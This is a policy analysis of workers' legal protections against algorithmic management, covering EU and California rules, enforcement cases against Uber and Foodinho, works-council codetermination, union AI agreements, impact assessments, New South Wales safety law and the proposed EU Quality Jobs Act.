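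If the score comes from an AI system, the AI Act will apply in the EU from December 2027. The warehouse would have to show that the manager had the competence, training, authority and support to oversee the system. That would be hard to show for a manager who has 15 seconds per case and no repair records. A regulator could fine the warehouse, but the Act would not entitle the picker to a new decision.

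The Platform Work Directive probably would not apply to a permanent employee of an ordinary warehouse. According to Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026), the directive can cover companies outside the gig economy if they provide services through websites or apps and organise the work with automated systems. But organising people's work must be an essential part of the company's service, which is doubtful for a shop that sends out its own goods.

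The rules would be different for a temporary picker who got her shifts through a staffing app. The app would probably count as a platform, so a human would have to decide whether to close her account, and she could demand written reasons and a review. Two people who used the same faulty scanner could therefore have different rights. The directive does not specify how carefully the decision-maker must consider the case. A court might follow the Amsterdam ruling and disregard a confirmation that took seconds.

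*Same Algorithm, Different Rights?*, an article on Wolters Kluwer's labour law blog, argues that this difference is hard to justify. Workers need an explanation and a review because a system has shaped a decision about their livelihood, whether or not they work through a platform. The article suggests using Convention No. 193 as a benchmark for ordinary workplaces, but accepts that some differences may be justified, for example where employees already have other ways to appeal.

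In California, by contrast, SB 947 will protect the permanent picker from July 2027, but not someone who works through an app as an independent contractor. The manager who confirmed the recommendation in 15 seconds had not corroborated it, so the warehouse would have broken the law if it relied primarily on the score. But if she had spent five minutes comparing the score with the scanner's log, she might have found that the two matched and approved the dismissal. SB 947 does not require anyone to read the repair record, which would have shown the mistake.

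California's privacy rules may protect the picker better. They also cover contractors, though only if the business is large enough or handles enough personal data. A manager who analysed no other relevant information would fail the rules' test of human involvement. If the warehouse offered an appeal in place of an opt-out, the reviewer would have to consider the picker's evidence, including any about her scanner. SB 947 excuses employers from similar notice duties in other state laws but leaves these privacy rules in place, so a large warehouse must comply with both SB 947 and the privacy rules.

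If the warehouse has a union, its collective agreement can waive SB 947, but it must do so explicitly, cover pay and working conditions, and provide "protection from algorithmic management". The law does not specify how strong that protection must be.

### Rules that are late or may change

Only four EU countries put the Platform Work Directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (2026). The Hungarian news report *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (444, 2026) lists them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, and adds that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) noted that in late November eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft.

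The delay matters because a directive does not normally impose duties on private companies until a country turns it into national law. A courier in Berlin cannot rely on Article 10 alone against the platform that closed his account. A German court should interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as it can, but it cannot impose a two-week deadline that German law does not contain.

The European Commission can take countries that miss the deadline to the Court of Justice, which can fine them. In 2025, Germany had to pay 34 million euros for implementing another directive, on whistleblowers, late. Silvia Rainone, a researcher at the European Trade Union Institute quoted in Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026), was not particularly surprised by the delays in countries with recent or upcoming elections. She was more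 worried that some governments would use the new laws to weaken existing protections, and named Czechia as a serious risk.

The GDPR may also change, because in November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package to simplify EU digital rules. Under the proposal, a company could claim that an automated decision was necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it, which would make the warehouse's weak defence much stronger. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the proposal would abandon the general ban on solely automated decisions.

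Member states seem to have resisted this change. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early compromise text in the Council, which represents national governments, appeared to have dropped it. The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026, and neither The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* nor Legal 500's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) mentions Article 22 among the changes. The European Parliament had not yet adopted its position in late November, so the final text could still change.

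The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for employment systems from August 2026 to December 2027. It adopted the amendment on 29 June 2026, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. Until the duties start, an employee in an ordinary EU workplace has to rely mainly on the GDPR and national employment law.

Convention No. 193 could take longest to have an effect. The ILO's conference adopted it by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions, but it binds countries only after they ratify it, as Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193 (12 June 2026)* (2026) points out. Governments, employers and workers all vote at the conference, so a large majority does not show that governments will ratify. The US government voted against it, and the UK, Canadian, Indian and Japanese governments were among those that abstained,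 according to Bot Populi, an online magazine about digital policy.

### Complaints, fines and reinstatements

Drivers and couriers have made the best-known attempts to use these rights. In February 2021 an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to reinstate five British drivers and one Portuguese driver and to pay them compensation. However, Uber had not appeared in court, so the judges did not test its claims about human review. The case shows that reinstatement is a possible remedy, but it is weak evidence that workers would win it when the company defends itself.

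Uber did defend itself in the cases that ended in the 2023 appeal rulings. The drivers went to court in 2020 and waited about two and a half years for a judgment that the human review had been symbolic. The court ordered Uber to give them information about the decisions. When Uber did not fully comply, another Amsterdam court ordered it in October 2023 to pay 584,000 euros in penalties. A driver who cannot work during such a long case needs another job well before it ends, even if he wins.

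He would probably also need help. A drivers' union and Worker Info Exchange, which helps workers obtain their data, supported the Amsterdam cases. The drivers relied on requests for access to their personal data, which anyone can make under the GDPR. *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (Turki, 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study which found that the Commission's simplification package would weaken workers' data rights. The Council also wants to make it easier for companies to deal with requests they consider unfounded or excessive. Workers could therefore lose an important source of evidence even if Article 22 stays as it is.

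Regulators can act without a worker suing. Italy's data protection authority fined Glovo's delivery company Foodinho 2.6 million euros in 2021. Among other failings, Foodinho had no proper procedure for riders to obtain human intervention or contest decisions that excluded them from work. The authority fined it another 5 million euros in 2024, after an investigation that began when a rider died during a delivery. The second fine concerned the data of more than 35,000 riders, so it amounted to less than 143 euros per rider, and the riders received none of the money.

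The authority had to act twice, which suggests that the first fine did not solve the problem. The amounts may have been too small, or the company may have changed its system too little. Fines also depend on what regulators choose to investigate. When more than 170 French drivers complained about Uber, the Dutch authority fined the company 10 million euros for making it difficult to access data and for giving drivers incomplete information about how it handled that data, but not for leaving decisions to software.

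Known cases against conventional employers are much rarer. Perhaps these employers usually involve a manager, as most companies in the Commission's survey said they did. Workers may also not know that software recommended their dismissal. Or they may have easier options, since in many European countries an employee can challenge an unfair dismissal in a labour court without proving anything about automation, whereas a self-employed driver often cannot. The small number of cases gives little reason to think that Article 22 often gets employees their jobs back, though it does not show that the article is useless to them.

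SB 947's enforcement provisions look weak, though nobody can yet know how well the law will work. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce it, and the penalty is $500 per violation. Legislators removed a provision that would have let workers sue for damages. The National Law Review argues that employees could still sue for penalties on the state's behalf under California's Private Attorneys General Act, though not for lost wages or distress. This is an interpretation, because SB 947 does not mention that act.

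If they are right, a picker who earned $800 a week and took eight weeks to find another job would lose $6,400. The act normally gives employees 35 per cent of the penalties, so she would receive $175 for one violation. Few people would sue for that unless a lawyer combined many cases.

The penalty may not deter employers much either. Suppose a proper investigation takes a manager two hours and costs the warehouse $100. If *p* is the chance that the state penalises a dismissal without one, skipping the investigation saves money whenever

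*p* × $500 < $100

which is whenever fewer than one in five such dismissals leads to a penalty. This leaves out legal costs, bad publicity and the punitive damages that SB 947 allows in civil actions, any of which could matter more than the penalty. A company that dismisses hundreds of people in the same way would also be a more attractive target for a prosecutor.

Other parts of the law are more useful to workers. The Labor Commissioner can order temporary relief during an investigation, which might keep the picker in her job. Once someone has shown that the employer used a system, the employer must prove that it complied or that it did not rely primarily on the system. But the clause on proof refers to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision" and omits dismissals, probably because legislators overlooked the clause when they took gig workers out of the bill. An employer could argue that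 the clause does not cover the picker's case.

Workers may do better under older laws against discrimination. ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* describes a lawsuit by current and former Meta employees, who claim that the company used AI systems and records of their keystrokes to help choose whom to lay off, and that this disadvantaged people on maternity or disability leave. A court has yet to decide these claims. The employees do not have to show that AI made the decisions alone, because discrimination can be unlawful whether a person or a machine made the selection.

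The No Robot Bosses Act, a US federal bill, would let people sue for their actual losses or for up to $20,000 per violation, rising to $40,000 if the employer broke the law wilfully or repeatedly. On the earlier assumptions, a $20,000 award would make skipping the investigation unprofitable if even one dismissal in 200 led to a successful claim. According to the National Law Review, the bill is unlikely to advance.

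A successful claim under most of these laws, like any individual appeal, may leave the score itself unchanged. The Platform Work Directive is stricter. When a decision infringes a worker's rights, the platform must take steps to prevent similar decisions, and if necessary change the system or stop using it.

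## Whether consultation, bargaining and limits on use protect agency better

A right to review can help a warehouse picker after software has recommended her dismissal, but her colleagues would gain more if the company had never installed a score that doesn't account for broken scanners. Consultation, collective agreements, impact assessments, bans and safety duties can change a system before it harms anyone. They can also limit targets and monitoring that never lead to a formal decision about one person. These measures should therefore protect job control and workers' collective say better than a right to review does, but researchers have rarely tested this. How well they work also depends heavily on whether workers' representatives can refuse a system or only comment on it.

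### From information to codetermination

The right to information is the weakest of these rights. From December 2027, for example, the EU's AI Act will require employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system. Consultation also lets workers object to a system, but not refuse it.

Managers at almost two thirds of the firms in the OECD survey said their firm consulted workers or their representatives about algorithmic management. TUAC objects that these consultations mostly involve managers. If so, they may miss what the company most needs to know, because the workers who use the tools, such as warehouse pickers with scanners, see when they fail.

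German law goes further. Section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act gives works councils, which employees elect to represent them, a right of codetermination over technical devices "designed" to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the employer and the works council cannot agree, either can go to a conciliation board made up of equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair, and the board's decision is binding. A works council can ask a court to stop an employer that installs such a device without an agreement or a decision by the board.

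An invented example shows how this changes the result. Suppose the warehouse can choose between two versions of its productivity score, and each side values them as follows:

| | Value to the company | Value to the pickers |
|---|---|---|
| Score as designed | +10 | −4 |
| Score that leaves out shifts with faulty scanners | +8 | +1 |
| No score | 0 | 0 |

If the company only has to consult, it can listen and still choose the first version. With codetermination, the works council can refuse that version, and both sides would rather have the second than no score. Choosing the second instead of the first leaves the company 2 worse off and the pickers 5 better off. But a veto can also block a useful system. If the only available score were worth +10 to the company and −1 to the pickers, the works council might refuse it unless the company offered something in return.

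German courts interpret the right broadly. Since the 1970s, the Federal Labour Court has held that a device is "designed" to monitor if it can do so, whatever the employer intends. In 2018 it applied this even to attendance records in an ordinary Excel spreadsheet. Employers complain that they have to negotiate about almost any software.

The right still has gaps because it depends on monitoring, not on how AI changes the work. In January 2024, a Hamburg labour court refused to stop a medical technology company from letting staff use ChatGPT through private accounts in their browsers. The employer could not see what staff did in those accounts, so it was not monitoring them. A works council in that position has no veto under no. 6, even though the tool may gradually change people's skills and tasks.

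Workers' individual rights limit what an employer and a works council can agree to, which can protect workers from a bad collective settlement. In 2017, Germany's Federal Labour Court struck down a conciliation board's decision that let an insurance company continuously record how its claims staff handled their work. The court found that monitoring on this scale violated the employees' personal rights.

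Fewer than one in ten eligible private-sector workplaces in Germany have a works council, but those that do employ roughly four in ten workers. Works councils also need to understand what they are approving. Since 2021, German law has not required a works council that has to assess AI to prove that it needs an outside expert, and the employer pays for the expert. Petzlberger, summarizing findings on AI at work in Austria, also concludes that works councils need technical skills to oversee AI projects.

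### The OECD experiment in three German firms

Supporters of consultation often cite an OECD experiment as evidence that consultation benefits both sides. *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025) describes the laboratory experiment, which involved workers at three German manufacturing firms and a simulated algorithmic management system whose settings could be changed to affect productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives discussed the system's design and agreed on one they believed would improve job quality and keep the firm's productivity gains.

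This result is more modest than descriptions of the experiment often suggest. The productivity gains were "preserved" in the participants' judgement. That judgement is some evidence, because managers have little reason to approve a design they expect to be costly, but it does not show what would happen after a year of real production. The abstract gives no effect sizes, and its main claim is that consultation can lead to such an agreement, not that it usually does.

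The setting also matters because German works councils can veto monitoring software, so managers there are used to needing their agreement. The same discussion might go differently in a firm whose managers could ignore it. Milanez recommends repeating the experiment with more participants and in other sectors and countries. It would also help to compare groups with different powers, such as workers who can only comment on the design and workers whose consent is required.

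The experiment does show that job quality and productivity need not conflict directly. It is evidence that a version like the second one in the invented warehouse example can exist.

### Other evidence on worker representation and technology

*Contested Transparency*, a study of more than 21,000 European workplaces, found that those with employee representation used more digital monitoring than those without.

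Better-run firms might have both employee representation and more monitoring, so the study also used legal thresholds. In many countries, the rules on representation depend on a workplace's number of employees. If a right to representation begins at 50 employees, for example, workplaces with 49 and 51 should be similar in most other ways, and a jump in monitoring between them is probably an effect of representation. The study also found a positive effect on monitoring with this method. The result applies most directly to workplaces near the thresholds and may not hold for a company with thousands of staff.

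*Contested Transparency* attributes the finding to the safeguards that representatives negotiate. Workers who know that a system will not be used to punish them resist it less, so the employer can use it for other purposes, such as improving the process. This fits the OECD's survey, in which firms without algorithmic management in France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Spain named staff resistance as their second most important reason for not using it, after cost. But monitoring would also go ahead if representatives approved everything they were shown. To find out whether workers kept more control, researchers would have to compare what the systems were allowed to do, or how much autonomy people reported.

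Other results are mixed. In a 2019 study, Sabrina Genz, Lutz Bellmann and Britta Matthes found that German workplaces with works councils had less digital equipment on average than those without, but more where many jobs were physically demanding. Works councils may welcome machines that spare people heavy lifting and be warier of other equipment. Stettes (2024), in *Transformation und die Rolle von Betriebsräten*, criticises studies that treat all works councils as alike, because councils differ in how willing they are to cooperate and how involved they get in particular subjects. An average can therefore combine councils that obtain real changes with others that sign whatever management gives them.

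The most discouraging evidence comes from Finland, where a 1991 law gave workers in firms with at least 150 employees a right to representation in the firm's decision-making. Jarkko Harju, Simon Jäger and Benjamin Schoefer found that the law had at most small positive effects on job security, health, wages and workers' own assessment of their jobs. Shop-floor representation, introduced in 2008, also made little difference. In interviews and surveys, people described representation more as a way to share information than as a source of power. It did not harm the firms, which if anything became slightly more productive.

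The Finnish laws gave workers a say in decisions but no power to block them. Their results are therefore a reason to expect little from consultation, but weaker evidence about codetermination. Finnish workers also already had strong unions, so another way to be heard may have added little.

Surveys are more favourable to consultation. According to the OECD's *AI and work*, workers report better outcomes from AI where employers consult them and provide training. TUAC cites Nordic evidence that algorithmic management does less harm where workers have substantial influence over company decisions. Research by Berlin's Weizenbaum Institute, described in heise online's *AI Turbo in Operation*, suggests that employees' acceptance of AI often depends on whether the works council is involved. These are correlations, and employers who consult their staff may also treat them better in other ways.

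### Three agreements on AI

Collective agreements can cover matters that German codetermination over monitoring does not, such as whether an employer may require people to use AI. Agreements on AI were still rare in 2022, when Holubová surveyed workers in Europe (*Algorithmisches Management*, 2022). Only a third of the respondents knew that their workplace used such tools, which makes it hard for a union to campaign on them. Some of the best-known clauses since then come from the American media industry, where workers' fear of being replaced led to long strikes.

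In 2023, the Writers Guild of America, which represents screenwriters, struck for 148 days before reaching an agreement with the film and television studios. The agreement bars studios from requiring writers to use AI, but lets writers choose to use it if the studio consents. Studios must tell writers if any material they give them was generated by AI. Such material does not count as "source material", a status that could otherwise reduce a writer's credit and pay.

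These clauses protect control over the work and still allow people who like the tools to use them. They bind only the studios, so the guild could not use the agreement against technology companies that had used writers' work to train AI. In December 2024, it publicly urged the studios to take legal action against those companies. Disclosure is also hard to check, since a writer may have no way of knowing that an executive's outline came from a chatbot.

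Members of SAG-AFTRA, the American performers' union, approved a new agreement with major video game companies in July 2025, after a strike of almost a year. Under the agreement, a company needs a performer's informed consent to create or use a digital replica of their voice or movements. During a strike, performers can also suspend their consent to the generation of new material.

The strike clause protects some of the leverage that Kulveit and colleagues expect workers to lose. Without it, a company could keep producing dialogue in the striking performers' voices. However, the clause does not stop a company from using a wholly synthetic voice.

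A dispute shortly before the agreement shows why individual consent may not be enough to protect other people's work. In May 2025, the game *Fortnite* introduced a Darth Vader who spoke in an AI version of the late James Earl Jones's voice. Jones's family had agreed, but SAG-AFTRA filed a complaint with the federal labour board, arguing that the company should have bargained first because other actors had previously earned money by imitating that voice in games.

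In November 2025, an arbitrator ruled that the American news organisation Politico had broken its agreement with its journalists' union in two uses of AI. The union had objected to AI summaries that Politico published live during political events in 2024 and to a tool that generated reports for subscribers. Under the agreement, management must give the union 60 days' notice of technology that would materially affect people's jobs and must bargain over it. If management uses AI to gather news, there must be human oversight and the results must meet the newsroom's ethical standards.

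The journalists only had to show that management had left out required steps, not that AI had dismissed anyone or that a reviewer had been careless. But the ruling came more than a year after the first summaries appeared, so a right meant to apply in advance may be enforced only afterwards. A clause barring the employer from using a disputed tool until the arbitrator had decided would be stronger.

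All three groups had unions and could cause their employers serious difficulty, but only about one in ten American employees belongs to a union. The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* proposes bargaining for whole sectors and industry boards that set standards, which could cover people whose own workplace has no union. Sector-wide rules would also apply to an employer's competitors, so accepting limits would put it at less of a disadvantage. However, these rules would have to be more general than the Politico clause, and might not cover the fault in one warehouse's scanners.

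### Impact assessments and bans

In an impact assessment, an employer examines a system's likely effects before using it. The Fair AI Regulations Act, a New Jersey bill, shows how strict a requirement for such assessments could be. Jackson Lewis' *New Regulation On Employer Use Of AI-Based Systems In Workplace?* (2026) explains that the bill would require an independent auditor to confirm that a tool serves a permitted purpose, such as safety or quality control, by the least invasive means and with the least data necessary. The report would go into a public register.

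Employers would also have to give employees and any union 60 days' notice, including a description of any productivity quotas. If the union raised concerns within 30 days, the employer would have to answer in writing before starting to use the tool. Any written answer would be enough, so this is consultation with a short delay. A Senate committee approved the bill by 5 votes to 0 on 1 October 2026, but it is not yet law and would take effect 18 months after enactment.

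An assessment helps the picker only if the auditor checks for the right problem. An auditor who checks whether the score treats men and women equally may never learn that it counts time lost to broken scanners against everyone. Talking to pickers would be an easy way to find out.

New York City's experience suggests that employers may also avoid assessments altogether. Since 2023, the city has required employers to publish an independent bias audit before they use certain automated hiring tools. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Many of the others may not have used a tool that the law covers. But employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, and outsiders cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law. A public register of every system in use would make this easier to check.

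Bans are simpler. Since February 2025, the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer cannot avoid the ban by adding a human reviewer or obtaining consent, and a worker doesn't need to show that the system harmed her. The New Jersey bill would also ban monitoring workers on breaks or off duty, and punishing workers solely because software recorded idle time or too few keystrokes.

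Lawmakers can ban only what they can define in advance. Few people defend software that reads employees' faces for signs of boredom, but many defend productivity scores, and banning all such scores would remove fair ones too. California limits quotas instead of banning them. Since 2022, large warehouses there have had to give workers written descriptions of their quotas, and may not set quotas that prevent workers from taking breaks or using the toilet. In 2024, the state fined Amazon 5.9 million dollars for 59,017 violations at two warehouses, mainly for failing to provide the descriptions. Amazon disputed the fine and denied having fixed quotas. The fine was about 100 dollars per violation, which is small for a company of Amazon's size, but the state did not have to examine any individual dismissal to impose it.

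### Software-set workloads as a safety hazard

In February 2026, the Australian state of New South Wales amended its work safety law. Its Digital Work Systems Act requires businesses to ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that the way a digital system allocates work does not put workers' health and safety at risk. Digital systems include algorithms, AI, online platforms and ordinary software, so the Act covers even a simple formula for warehouse picking rates.

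A business must consider whether the system leads to any of the following:

- excessive or unreasonable workloads
- excessive or unreasonable metrics for assessing and tracking performance
- excessive or unreasonable monitoring or surveillance
- unlawful discrimination

This treats an impossible picking rate as a safety hazard, like an unguarded machine. The business must look for the danger and reduce it before anyone is hurt, and it cannot meet that duty by letting workers appeal after they collapse. How much it must do depends on how likely and serious the harm is, what the business knows or should know, and what a remedy would cost.

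Suppose the software raises the rate from 100 to 130 items an hour, and pickers can keep up only by running. Nobody has been disciplined, so there is no decision for a reviewer to examine. Under the New South Wales law, the workload itself could be a breach, and the state's safety regulator could order the warehouse to change the workload. The pickers' elected safety representatives could also use their existing powers to demand improvements or, if the danger were serious and immediate, to stop the work.

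The safety duty is less useful to the picker with the faulty scanner. Her dismissal may be unfair even if the workload is not dangerous, and safety law gives her no general right to a new decision. If the warehouse punished everyone for scanner faults, she could argue that the metric was unreasonable and that the pressure harmed people's mental health, but she would still need employment law to get her job back. Safety law also protects health rather than agency. A system that dictated every movement at a comfortable pace might comply while leaving workers no discretion, although Karasek's findings suggest that very low discretion can be a health risk.

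The most disputed part of the law lets union officials who hold a safety entry permit and suspect a breach require the business to help them inspect the relevant system. Business groups objected that this would expose confidential information and give unions a way to pursue other disputes. Unions replied that nobody can investigate a workload set by software without seeing how the software sets it. Both concerns are reasonable, and limits on what officials may copy or disclose could partly address the employers' concern. It is too early to know whether the law will reduce workloads.

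### The EU's Quality Jobs Act

The European Union may soon combine several of these measures. On 17 December 2025, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose legislation in its resolution *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). Parliament made the request under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the Commission to refuse but requires it to give reasons. In November, members of Parliament had called for human supervision of all algorithmic decisions at work and a ban on access to data about workers' psychological state, location and private communications, according to elDiarioAR's *La Unión Europea evalúa una ley para limitar los algoritmos*.

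The Commission had begun its own consultation on a Quality Jobs Act on 4 December. The Brussels Times' *Labour exploitation and AI oversight targeted in EU’s push* reports that it heard from 12 trade unions and 22 employers' organisations in the first round. The second round ran from 20 July to 28 September 2026. Infobae's *Bruselas consulta a sindicatos y patronales sobre la futura Ley de Empleo* (2026) reports that the Commission was considering rules to make automated decisions transparent, put them under human oversight and prevent excessive surveillance.

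In July, *Towards a quality jobs act* (Pape, 2026), a briefing for the Parliament, noted that the Commission might not propose new measures in all the areas it had raised. Money.ro's *UE pregătește noi reguli pentru piața muncii* reported that the Commission had not decided whether to include an explicit right to contest algorithmic decisions. The Commission had also not confirmed whether there would be one directive or several, according to DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act*. On 30 November, Aloisi and De Stefano wrote that Executive Vice-President Roxana Mînzatu hoped the Commission would adopt the proposal in early December, with a chapter on algorithmic management. Its wording was not yet public.

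Unions mainly fear that the proposal will be too weak. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2026) called for binding legislation in the first round. In a statement published by industriAll Europe, it said the second round covered the right issues but its proposals were not ambitious enough. It objected especially to the non-legislative options the Commission often listed, such as guidance.

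Aloisi and De Stefano want the Act to promote bargaining over the introduction, design and substantial modification of these systems, even while an agreement is in force. They argue that pay, hours and targets are traditional subjects of negotiation, and that an employer who builds them into purchased software can make them look like technical necessities. Under their proposal, workplaces without a union would have joint committees. Employers would have to suspend harmful systems and would remain responsible for software they had bought.

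Employers reply that existing law already provides much of this. BusinessEurope lists ten applicable laws, and its argument has some basis, since a 1989 EU directive obliges employers to assess risks to workers' health and to consult workers about the health effects of new technology. An employer could fairly ask why unions want a new law instead of better enforcement of the directive. The unions' best answer is that these duties concern health and give workers no right to bargain over a target that is unfair but safe.

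The two sides also disagree about the voluntary solutions that BusinessEurope prefers. In 2020 the main European union and employer federations signed a framework agreement on digitalisation that included a principle of human control over AI. They left it to their national members to carry out, and two years later Holubová found little bargaining on the subject. Talks between the federations on telework and the right to disconnect failed in 2023. Unions can point to this record when employers ask for more time. Employers can answer that a single EU law will poorly suit both a bakery with six staff and a warehouse with 600. That is a good argument for exempting small firms from paperwork, but not for letting them set dangerous workloads.

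Polish businesses were more worried about the planned rules on subcontracting than about the AI chapter. Robert Lisicki of Lewiatan, a Polish employers' confederation, thought the Commission had described the opportunities and risks of algorithmic management in a balanced way, according to Otto's *Pracodawcy ostrzegają przed rewolucją w podwykonawstwie*. That leaves some room for compromise on AI, particularly on transparency, which restricts employers less than a veto would.

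Even a strong proposal would take years to apply in warehouses. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, and countries had until December 2026 to put it into national law. At the same speed, a directive proposed in December 2026 would not have to be in national law until the end of 2031. By then, many employers will have installed the systems it is meant to govern. Rules on "substantial modification" would then matter more than rules on introducing systems, because they would give workers a say each time an employer significantly changed a system it already used.
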